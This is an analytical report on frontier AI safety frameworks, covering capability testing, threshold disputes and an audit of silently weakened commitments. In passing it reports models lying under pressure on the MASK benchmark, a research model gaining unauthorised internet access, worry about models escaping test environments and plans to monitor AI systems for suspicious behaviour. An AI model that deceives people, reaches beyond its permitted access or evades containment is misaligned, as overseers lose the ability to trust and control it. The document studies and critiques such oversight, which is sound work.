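Safety staff are the most obvious other explanation for the testing. People at all three companies were testing for dangerous abilities before any framework required it, and many would presumably have continued. Their early work is strong evidence that frameworks did not start this kind of testing, but weaker evidence about whether it would have stayed on schedule once products multiplied and release dates tightened. Anthropic says its policy acts as a "forcing function" that makes busy teams do work that competes with commercial priorities. This is the company's view of its own policy, but it fits the complaint about the three-month rule, since staff free to choose would have tested less often and more thoroughly.

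Governments began testing models at nearly the same time as developers introduced their frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has evaluated leading systems since November 2023, in areas critical to national security and public safety. That was two months after Anthropic's first policy, a month before OpenAI's and six months before Google's. Government testing could therefore have influenced the later two, but it cannot explain Anthropic's original rule. It explains the growth of outside testing better than it explains developers' internal testing schedules, although a developer that expects outside experts to test its model has good reason to run the same tests first.

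Customer demand explains much less of the weapons testing. Few buyers of a coding assistant will ask how much it would help a novice make a pathogen, and buyers could hardly check the answer. Demand is a more plausible explanation for cyber tests, because a business that connects a model to its own systems has a direct interest in what the model can do there. Commercial interest is most visible in the measures of AI-written code, since Anthropic and Google both released them without any framework requiring it.

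Imitation is harder to separate from the effect of frameworks, because companies also copied each other's frameworks. The twelve frameworks that METR compared list similar risks. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, at least ten cover cyberattacks, and six cover automated AI research. Copying could explain this similarity, but so could companies taking advice from the same small group of experts. If a company began testing for weapons risks because a rival's framework listed them, that framework did affect testing, though not at the company that wrote it.

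These explanations can each be partly true. The early projects are strong evidence that the tests themselves came from safety staff. The deadlines, tracked levels and sabotage reports suggest that the frameworks made testing more regular and led companies to write down what the results meant. We can't tell from timing how much government testers added.

### Risks that the frameworks leave out

Frameworks could not have improved testing on subjects they leave out, and the same list from METR shows several of these. Only Google DeepMind and Nvidia cover manipulation, and only Cohere and Nvidia cover unlawful discrimination. None of the twelve frameworks covers privacy, environmental damage or the treatment of the people who label training data. These are largely the subjects on which Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues found little or nothing in developers' release reports.

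We would expect this match if frameworks direct testing effort, but it does not prove that they do, because frameworks tend to list dangers that developers already worry about and know how to test. Bias is an especially informative case because developers already had working tests for it when they left it out of most of the frameworks. If bias tests lose their place in the schedule, most of these policies give bias researchers no threshold or deadline to hold the company to.

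## What happens when a test result would force a costly decision?

If a test result obliges a company to delay a model or pay for expensive safeguards, the people who run the test have a reason to hope for a reassuring answer. They can get one without falsifying anything, by choosing an easier test, reading an ambiguous score generously, or deciding that the rule doesn't apply to this model. Suppose a model is exactly at a threshold, and each of four reasonable tests independently has a 50% chance of placing it below. If the company can decide afterwards which test counts, its chance of getting the result it wants is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

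Frontier safety frameworks are exposed to this problem because the company that interprets the test results would also bear the cost of acting on them. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, mainly to work on its own. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds for weapons and automated research within two years. People at the company understood the old policy to require Anthropic to then protect its models against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

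Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky was defending the removal of the rule that caused this pressure, so he had a reason to emphasise it. But his description is probably accurate, because such pressure is awkward for an employee to admit and anyone would expect it given the stakes. His view that the calls were reasonable is harder to rely on, because people under pressure are often poor judges of whether they have given in to it, and outsiders don't have the evidence to check.

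The pressure also depends on how much a bad result would disrupt a developer's plans. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each had ambiguous evidence about whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, but they could build the safeguards their policies required and still release the models.

### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Earlier models had run under the lighter ASL-2. The ASL-3 protections are meant to stop people from using a model to make weapons and to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its weights.

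The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial described in Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, compared with 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with the more capable Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calculated that Sonnet 4 had multiplied scores by 1.70 and Opus 4 by 2.53.

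Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, so a company that wanted to declare the model safe could have done so. Anthropic instead decided that the result was too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3. This was sensible, because the ratio would have reached 2.8 if the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, and in groups this small, a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

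The trial could hardly have produced a clearly alarming result, either. The internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high. Anthropic also gave an alternative danger level, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if this means the difference between the two groups' averages, a perfect score would have produced an uplift of only 0.75.

Anthropic's other tests pointed in different directions.

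| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Under 50% rules out ASL-3; over 80% indicates it | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 already was |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
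| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

These results could have supported either decision, but the policy counted an inconclusive result as a bad one, which settled the matter. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* nevertheless presents the step as proactive and says the policy allowed the company to err on the side of caution. It also says the higher standard is required for any model that Anthropic has not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, which makes the step sound less optional.

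It is less clear that Claude Opus 4's scores caused Anthropic to give it ASL-3 protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would get these protections, whether or not it had determined that they were necessary. It decided this partly because Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some of the weapons tests, so earlier results influenced the decision even if those for Opus 4 came too late to matter much. Claude Sonnet 4, tested in the same round as Opus 4, scored lower and did not get the protections.

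The danger itself remained very uncertain. Every participant in the planning trial made critical errors, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a 2024 laboratory pilot in which people with Claude did no better than people with only the internet. The pilot involved eight people and fairly basic procedures, so it could have missed a real effect. Karnofsky wrote more than nine months after the release that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, judged that Anthropic was largely justified in activating the protections, although they thought the tests could provide only limited evidence.

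Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later sounded more certain in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He wrote that by mid-2025 models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, and that this had led to the decision. The published planning trial supports a narrower claim because it measured the quality of written plans, not anyone's chance of making a weapon.

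Anthropic accepted a continuing cost by adding classifiers, separate models that read what goes into and comes out of Claude and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Amodei said they account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. They also block some legitimate questions, so staff have to handle complaints and decide which customers to exempt. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights.

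Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse as they are without something much like its policy. The work needed help from busy people in many departments, some of whom disagreed about what was dangerous, and a public goal backed by the company's leaders made it harder to put off. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, which makes his account more credible, since he helped invent these policies and might be expected to praise their results.

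### OpenAI's first "High" model for biology

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT agent* system card says OpenAI treated the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

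The results were mostly unspectacular. On questions about fixing failed virology experiments, the agent scored no higher than earlier models, although all of them beat the human average of 40%. It was better than any earlier model at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures but scored below the median expert's 42%. On questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print, the models beat a strong individual scientist's 63% but not the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

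Outside testers found larger differences on tasks where the agent could use search. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that depended on finding the right publications. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model had averaged 1.5. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help people with some laboratory experience, but still made errors that could set them back by months.

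OpenAI said that its previous models had already been close to the High threshold, and that small improvements could together push a model over it even if none looked important alone. This is a good argument for caution, but it makes the timing hard to explain. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* (2025), a critique from the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that o3 had performed similarly on OpenAI's tests and had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI had never explained why o3 did not provide meaningful help, and the critic couldn't tell what result OpenAI would have found worrying.

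OpenAI's safeguards applied to every conversation with the agent. A fast classifier picked out anything related to biology and passed it to a second model, which decided whether the answer was safe to show. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes block safe uses in order to catch more of the dangerous answers. It also planned to give vetted researchers a less restricted version. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in its assessment *Risky Business* for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence.

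OpenAI and Anthropic had both prepared their safeguards in advance. OpenAI's built on more than a year of work, and Anthropic had begun preparing before it knew how Opus 4 would score. A responsible company would prepare this way, and encouraging it may be the main benefit of announcing thresholds early. But neither case shows what happens when a bad result arrives before the safeguards are ready. A company that controls the timing could wait to declare a threshold crossed until it was ready for the consequences, although there is no direct evidence that either company did so.

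At OpenAI, the High classification soon became normal. *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex*, the system card for a coding model released in February 2026, treats the model as High in biology "like other recent models". By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*, the new models for ChatGPT were High in both biology and cybersecurity. Once a company applies the same safeguards to nearly every model, another High result adds little burden, and the company has less reason to avoid one.

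### Disputes over whether a rule applied

The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, collected three other cases that went less smoothly. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) sets out the group's case against OpenAI, Google and xAI. The group wants stricter rules, so it has an interest in finding violations, but it also reports how each company defended itself.

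The OpenAI dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project argued that the classification should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in case the model used its hacking ability in ways nobody had asked for. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on a later page that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

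OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. But AI Lab Watch had complained seven months earlier that the framework was ambiguous about this trigger and that OpenAI did not seem to measure autonomy, so OpenAI's reply was not simply an excuse made up afterward.

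OpenAI's interpretation has a serious weakness even if the wording was ambiguous. If the duty depends on an ability that the company can't reliably measure, no test is likely to trigger it. OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently within a single release, assuming that the model might have High cyber ability because it could not be sure, but not making the same assumption about autonomy.

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer about hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any new evaluations. A spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations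 applied. When the group asked again, Google said that it had also "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had shown the update to be safe enough to release.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days later, with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which would mean Google had pointed to tests of the older one. This is plausible but not certain, since a model can improve a great deal on reasoning puzzles if it has more time to think. However, the rule as Gallagher quotes it depends on how much performance improved, not on the underlying model, and a gain of 53 points looks material. If Google did run the additional tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the update without sharing the results, much as its spokesperson said of Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier.

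xAI had the clearest rule of the three. Its framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

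A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but that must be a slip, because the limit is on lying and xAI would not have needed to claim an exemption for an honesty rate of 71.9%. Both figures must be rates of dishonesty, so Grok 4.1 Thinking passed by one percentage point. On a test of 1,000 questions, a typical chance error would be about 1.6 points, so a score of 49% would be poor evidence that the true rate was below half. The limit is also very lenient, because it allows a model to lie nearly half the time.

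Each of these companies argued, without disputing any test score, that its rule did not require what its critics thought it did. No independent body could settle the question before release. At xAI, a precise number made the problem easy to see, but the company still decided that the number was irrelevant.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic instead changed its rule openly. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, the company no longer promised to pause if it could not keep risks below acceptable levels.

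That promise had never been unconditional. According to GovAI, the original version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless and clearly malicious developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make a case to the US government for regulation.

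Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if these are more effective and cost about the same. More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic will adopt these if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

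Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports partly replace the old promise. The Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as public but non-binding, and the company will grade its own progress towards them. One goal is to develop a red-teaming method that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. In the Risk Reports, Anthropic judges the overall level of risk and must explain any gap between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry.

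Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", since models passed most of the quick biology tests but this did not prove that they were dangerous. Slower studies didn't help much, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, Anthropic doubted that any company could meet the highest security standards alone, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND described the top standard as "currently not possible".

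In 2025, Anthropic could treat the ambiguity as if it were danger because the required safeguards were manageable. This was harder in 2026, when the same doubt might require the company to stop for years. Karnofsky argues that such a pause would look like crying wolf, since Anthropic could not show that the risk was high, and that some competitors would see it as an opportunity.

He also argues that the new policy should improve measurement, because a Risk Report only has to describe the risk, so the people writing it have less reason to reach a particular conclusion. GovAI similarly points out that if Anthropic had kept the old promise and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to the risk from other developers' models. But the incentive remains in version 3.0, which allows Anthropic to proceed partly on the basis of such an argument.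 The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must first approve the report.

Removing the consequence also has a drawback, because the threat of having to stop gave Anthropic a strong reason to finish its safeguards and develop tests that could clear a model convincingly. Karnofsky replies that most of the old policy's force came from embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews, and that the Roadmap can still create these pressures. He admits it is an open question whether they will be enough. His best example, the work on ASL-3, took place while Anthropic still faced the threat of having to stop, so it can't show how well the other pressures work alone.

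Critics of the change also worried about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, though he never thought a unilateral pause was a good goal. Gallagher notes that researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

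Williams and Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their policies without adding the new reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also suggest some relatively modest commitments that Anthropic didn't make, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. This criticism is strong because competition explains why a company might refuse to stop alone, but not why it can't promise to employ a minimum number of safety researchers.

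### Declaring the AI research threshold

Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching: the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Earlier in February 2026, Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. Crossing it would have obliged the company to write an "affirmative case" that the risks were acceptable. The new policy kept only the higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and replaced the duty to write the case with a recommendation to the industry. The timing looks convenient, although Karnofsky had been pushing for changes for about a year.

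Nine months later, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the remaining threshold. The declaration appeared in an amended securities filing, the document in which a company describes itself to investors before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said it was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models, though the policy allows either basis.

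Five days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. This doesn't quite settle whether observed progress had met the threshold, because Anthropic's policy uses 2018 to 2024 as its baseline and concerns overall capability, which may not rise as fast as performance on well-specified tasks.

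The declaration is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument that companies will be franker when the consequences are milder. According to GovAI, reaching this threshold under version 3.0 commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap, whereas Karnofsky feared that reaching it under the old policy would mean a unilateral pause. But in a separate review that month, METR said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August Risk Report, so removing the penalty had not been enough to make the company's own account accurate. METR's work may also have prompted the declaration, and a company selling shares has other reasons to tell investors that it expects rapid progress.

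### Did test results cause the 2026 pauses?

OpenAI and Anthropic did both slow down in 2026, though mostly not because a model had crossed a threshold in a test.

OpenAI's August pause is the most likely exception. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and its framework called for a halt at that level. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). The timing is consistent with a response to the threshold. But the pause covered only part of the company's training, and it came as OpenAI was rewriting its rules after a breach involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The test results, the breach, or both could have led to the pause.

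OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had to suspend evaluations too, because a test can itself be dangerous if the model can escape the test environment. OpenAI has since removed live internet access from frontier training and set up a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

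On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had declared the AI research threshold met. The same expectation of faster progress may have influenced both decisions, but version 3.0 did not require a pause at that point, so the delay looks like a judgement by the company's leaders rather than the automatic result of an evaluation.

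Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This is closer to the old if-then rule because it makes a release depend on a safeguard. Holding back a finished product may also cost a company more than starting a training run late. The training delay was fairly small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's willingness to accept such a short delay is weak evidence that it would accept the multi-year pause Karnofsky thought the old policy might require.

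## Do written commitments to test survive when frameworks are revised?

Anthropic's promise to pause is the best-known commitment a developer has removed from its framework, but developers have also rewritten many less prominent clauses on when to test, how to test and whom to involve. Nothing in the frameworks prevents this. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has always been able to revise its policy.

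### How firm was the text to begin with?

When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks, they gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best clause that any of the twelve had written on each of the 65 criteria. The 54% comes from the newest version of their paper, which also discusses Anthropic's revision of February 2026. Other versions give slightly different figures.

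The criteria fall into four parts. Despite its name, the part on risk analysis and evaluation mostly covers how much risk a company will accept and where it sets its thresholds. The median score on this part was 17%, and a company that copied the best clause for each criterion would score only 39%, the lowest such maximum of the four parts. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying their capability thresholds. OpenAI scored higher because it defines one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement as a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as the maximum share of bypass attempts that may succeed.

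Stelling and colleagues also scored promises about running tests, and a few were strong. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how it would match its elicitation to what real attackers could do, while five companies scored zero. On how often to test, Anthropic scored 100% and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90%, but seven companies scored 10% or less. Promises about outside testers were weak across all companies, and no company promised to let them write their reports without interference.

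These scores rate companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a careful company that writes little will score badly. Stelling and colleagues ignored anything outside the frameworks, including research on open-ended red-teaming that Anthropic published in 2022, because they could not tell whether the company had kept up the practice. They also did not judge whether thresholds were set at sensible levels. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

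Both high scores for frequency are also out of date, because the companies have since replaced the clauses that were scored. Anthropic replaced its fixed triggers for a full assessment with a schedule for Risk Reports. Naver had aimed to test every quarter, and sooner if a model's performance rose sixfold. In July 2026 it switched to an assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards.

### How many commitments survived?

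To find out how common such changes are, Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks. Companies had replaced nine of these files without changing the version label. For twelve revisions by seven companies, Zhu then matched each commitment in the old text with its counterpart in the new one. The comparison covered 710 commitments, including about 170 that appeared only in the new text.

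Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold or trigger, who had to act, how binding the duty was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Rewording a sentence without changing its force did not count, but replacing "will" with "may" did. The table shows what happened to the old commitments. The number left unchanged is calculated from Zhu's other counts.

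| Revision | Old commitments | Unchanged | Strengthened | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 73 | 16 | 10 | 47 | 22 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 41 | 9 | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 33 | 9 | 7 | 17 | 8 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 40 | 27 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 69 | 9 | 4 | 56 | 26 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 49 | 25 | 13 | 11 | 57 |
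| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 39 | 23 | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Naver, July 2026 | 17 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 9 |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025–26 | 175 | 109 | 23 | 43 | 22 |

Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to a less binding place. The share of all commitments that became weaker was smaller, because many did not change. Of the 536 old commitments in the table, about 43% were unchanged after a revision, 43% became weaker and 14% became stronger. The largest revisions left far fewer commitments unchanged. For example, only nine of the 69 commitments in Anthropic's previous policy survived unchanged in version 3.0.

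The 75% also leaves out new commitments. If these count as material changes too, the share that weakened a framework falls to about 48%. That figure probably understates the weakening, since it treats all commitments as equally important. Meta added 57 commitments in April 2026, but it also changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and dozens of minor additions might not make up for that. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the share of weakenings among changes to existing commitments falls from 75% to 70%.

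### What did the companies tell their readers?

Few people compare two long policies line by line, so most rely on the company's own account of what it changed, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu checked each material change against that account and put it in one of three groups.

- **Announced.** Someone who read only the account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta's change to its rule on high-risk models belongs here, because the company put it in the changelog.
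- **Partly announced.** The company mentioned the commitment, or the class it belonged to, without explaining the change. Microsoft, for example, said it was "adjusting" how often it updated its framework. It had in fact gone from discussing improvements every six months to doing so at least every twelve.
- **Silent.** The company published an account but did not identify the change at all.

Zhu's silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form. The strict rate treats a partial announcement as silence, and the lenient rate does not:

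strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it made 42 material changes, of which it announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The share of unannounced changes is 10/42, or 0.24, on a lenient count, and 24/42, or 0.57, on a strict count that includes the partly announced ones. Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its framework. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27, which gives a lenient rate of 27/86, or 0.31, and a strict rate of 58/86, or 0.67.

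Across the eight revisions that companies publicly explained, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%. xAI did not explain any of its four revisions, so they have no rate.

Anthropic's case shows that a company can explain a revision at length and still leave readers unsure what changed. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 and was open about dropping its promise to pause, but it listed only three separate items. It did not mention, for instance, that it had removed a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no threshold yet. The company published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. (Zhu's text gives the total as seven, but the accompanying table lists eight.)

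Companies also described weakened commitments more vaguely than strengthened ones. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings had the higher rate in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient count, the figures were 33% and 30%, so companies were about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening. The vaguer descriptions need not be deliberate. Zhu suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about whatever they have just added.

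### What happened to the clauses on testing?

Zhu gives separate figures for six kinds of "evidentiary" commitment, which concern how a company will gather and use evidence about risk. These commitments matter most for measurement.

| Subject of the commitment | Material changes with an account | Silent, strict count | Silent, lenient count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks to test for | 28 | 46% | 25% |
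| When to test, and what counts as crossing a threshold | 60 | 60% | 18% |
| How to test | 58 | 72% | 41% |
| Outside testers | 17 | 59% | 41% |
| Publishing methods and results | 42 | 69% | 29% |
| What follows from a result | 57 | 53% | 28% |

Readers could identify only about a quarter of the changes to testing methods from the companies' accounts, though the groups are small and Zhu draws no conclusion from the differences between them. Outsiders already have the least information about testing methods, so anyone who wants to know whether a framework changed how a company tests has to compare the old and new texts directly.

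Revisions often removed numbers from thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework once included a threshold that would be met if AI led to progress in the field "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In September 2025 the company changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Under Zhu's own coding rules, an example introduced by "e.g." is not part of the rule, so removing "2x" alone arguably shouldn't count as a material change. But the company also removed the baseline years, so it is unclear which period's rates to use for comparison.

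A further edit to the same sentence may matter more for testing. The old level covered a model that "can or has been" used to accelerate AI development, and the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. A company can test before release whether a model could speed up research, but it can find out whether the model has done so only after people have used it. Read literally, the new wording means no test before use could show that a model had reached the level.

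xAI removed the clearest number in any of these frameworks. Its limit on lying, measured by the MASK benchmark, was still in the December 2025 version. By June 2026 the company had replaced it with a general promise to decide whether each risk was acceptable, with a margin of security. The old limit was so lenient that the loss in safety may be small, but it had at least let outsiders point to a model that exceeded it.

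An earlier change at xAI looks worse. Stelling and colleagues report that the company's draft framework, from February 2025, contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. The draft was not a commitment, and xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but it gave none.

Two companies gave themselves more discretion over outside testing. In 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could test its models in more depth. The 2025 version of its framework leaves third-party evaluation up to the company, a change OpenAI did not mention in its twelve-item changelog. xAI's draft committed the company to having external red teams test its safeguards. Its August 2025 version said only that xAI "may" give such teams,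 or government agencies, unredacted copies of what it publishes, which would not let them run tests themselves.

Companies also softened the consequences of a bad result. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with the required safety procedures. In October 2024, more than a year before it openly dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic replaced part of this commitment with a duty to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account of that revision. The 2024 policy still required a pause in training in some circumstances.

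Companies sometimes change a framework without changing its version number. Most of the nine files they replaced this way differed only in spelling, links or layout. But in March 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework while still calling it version 1.1. The original text covered models that would match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, and Meta deleted the words "match or". Copies of version 1.1 therefore differ on which models Meta promised to assess. They also differ on the condition under which Meta would not release a model.

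### Did revisions become clearer in 2026?

California's Senate Bill 53, which covers how large developers revise their frameworks, took effect on 1 January 2026. Zhu compared the three revisions completed before that date with the five completed after it, leaving out xAI because it published no accounts.

| | Before 2026 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes | 153 | 239 |
| Silent, strict count | 60% | 67% |
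| Silent, lenient count | 23% | 35% |

These rates rose, though they should have fallen if the law had made companies explain their changes more clearly. The rise is weak evidence that the law failed, because the two groups contain different companies, with Meta, Microsoft and Naver appearing only in the later one. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Among changes to existing commitments, the share that weakened them fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. This last comparison includes xAI, unlike the earlier ones.

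### How reliable is the count?

Zhu, the study's only author, designed the coding rules, and no other person independently coded the changes. A version of Claude assisted with the first pass through all 710 commitments, and other runs and versions of Claude then checked the results. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases. Anthropic makes Claude, and its two framework revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the silent revision rates. Anthropic's rates are close to the average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but human coders would have been a better check.

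The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger, but much less on whether the company had announced the change. On announcement, two other Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's decisions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change had been announced or only partly announced.

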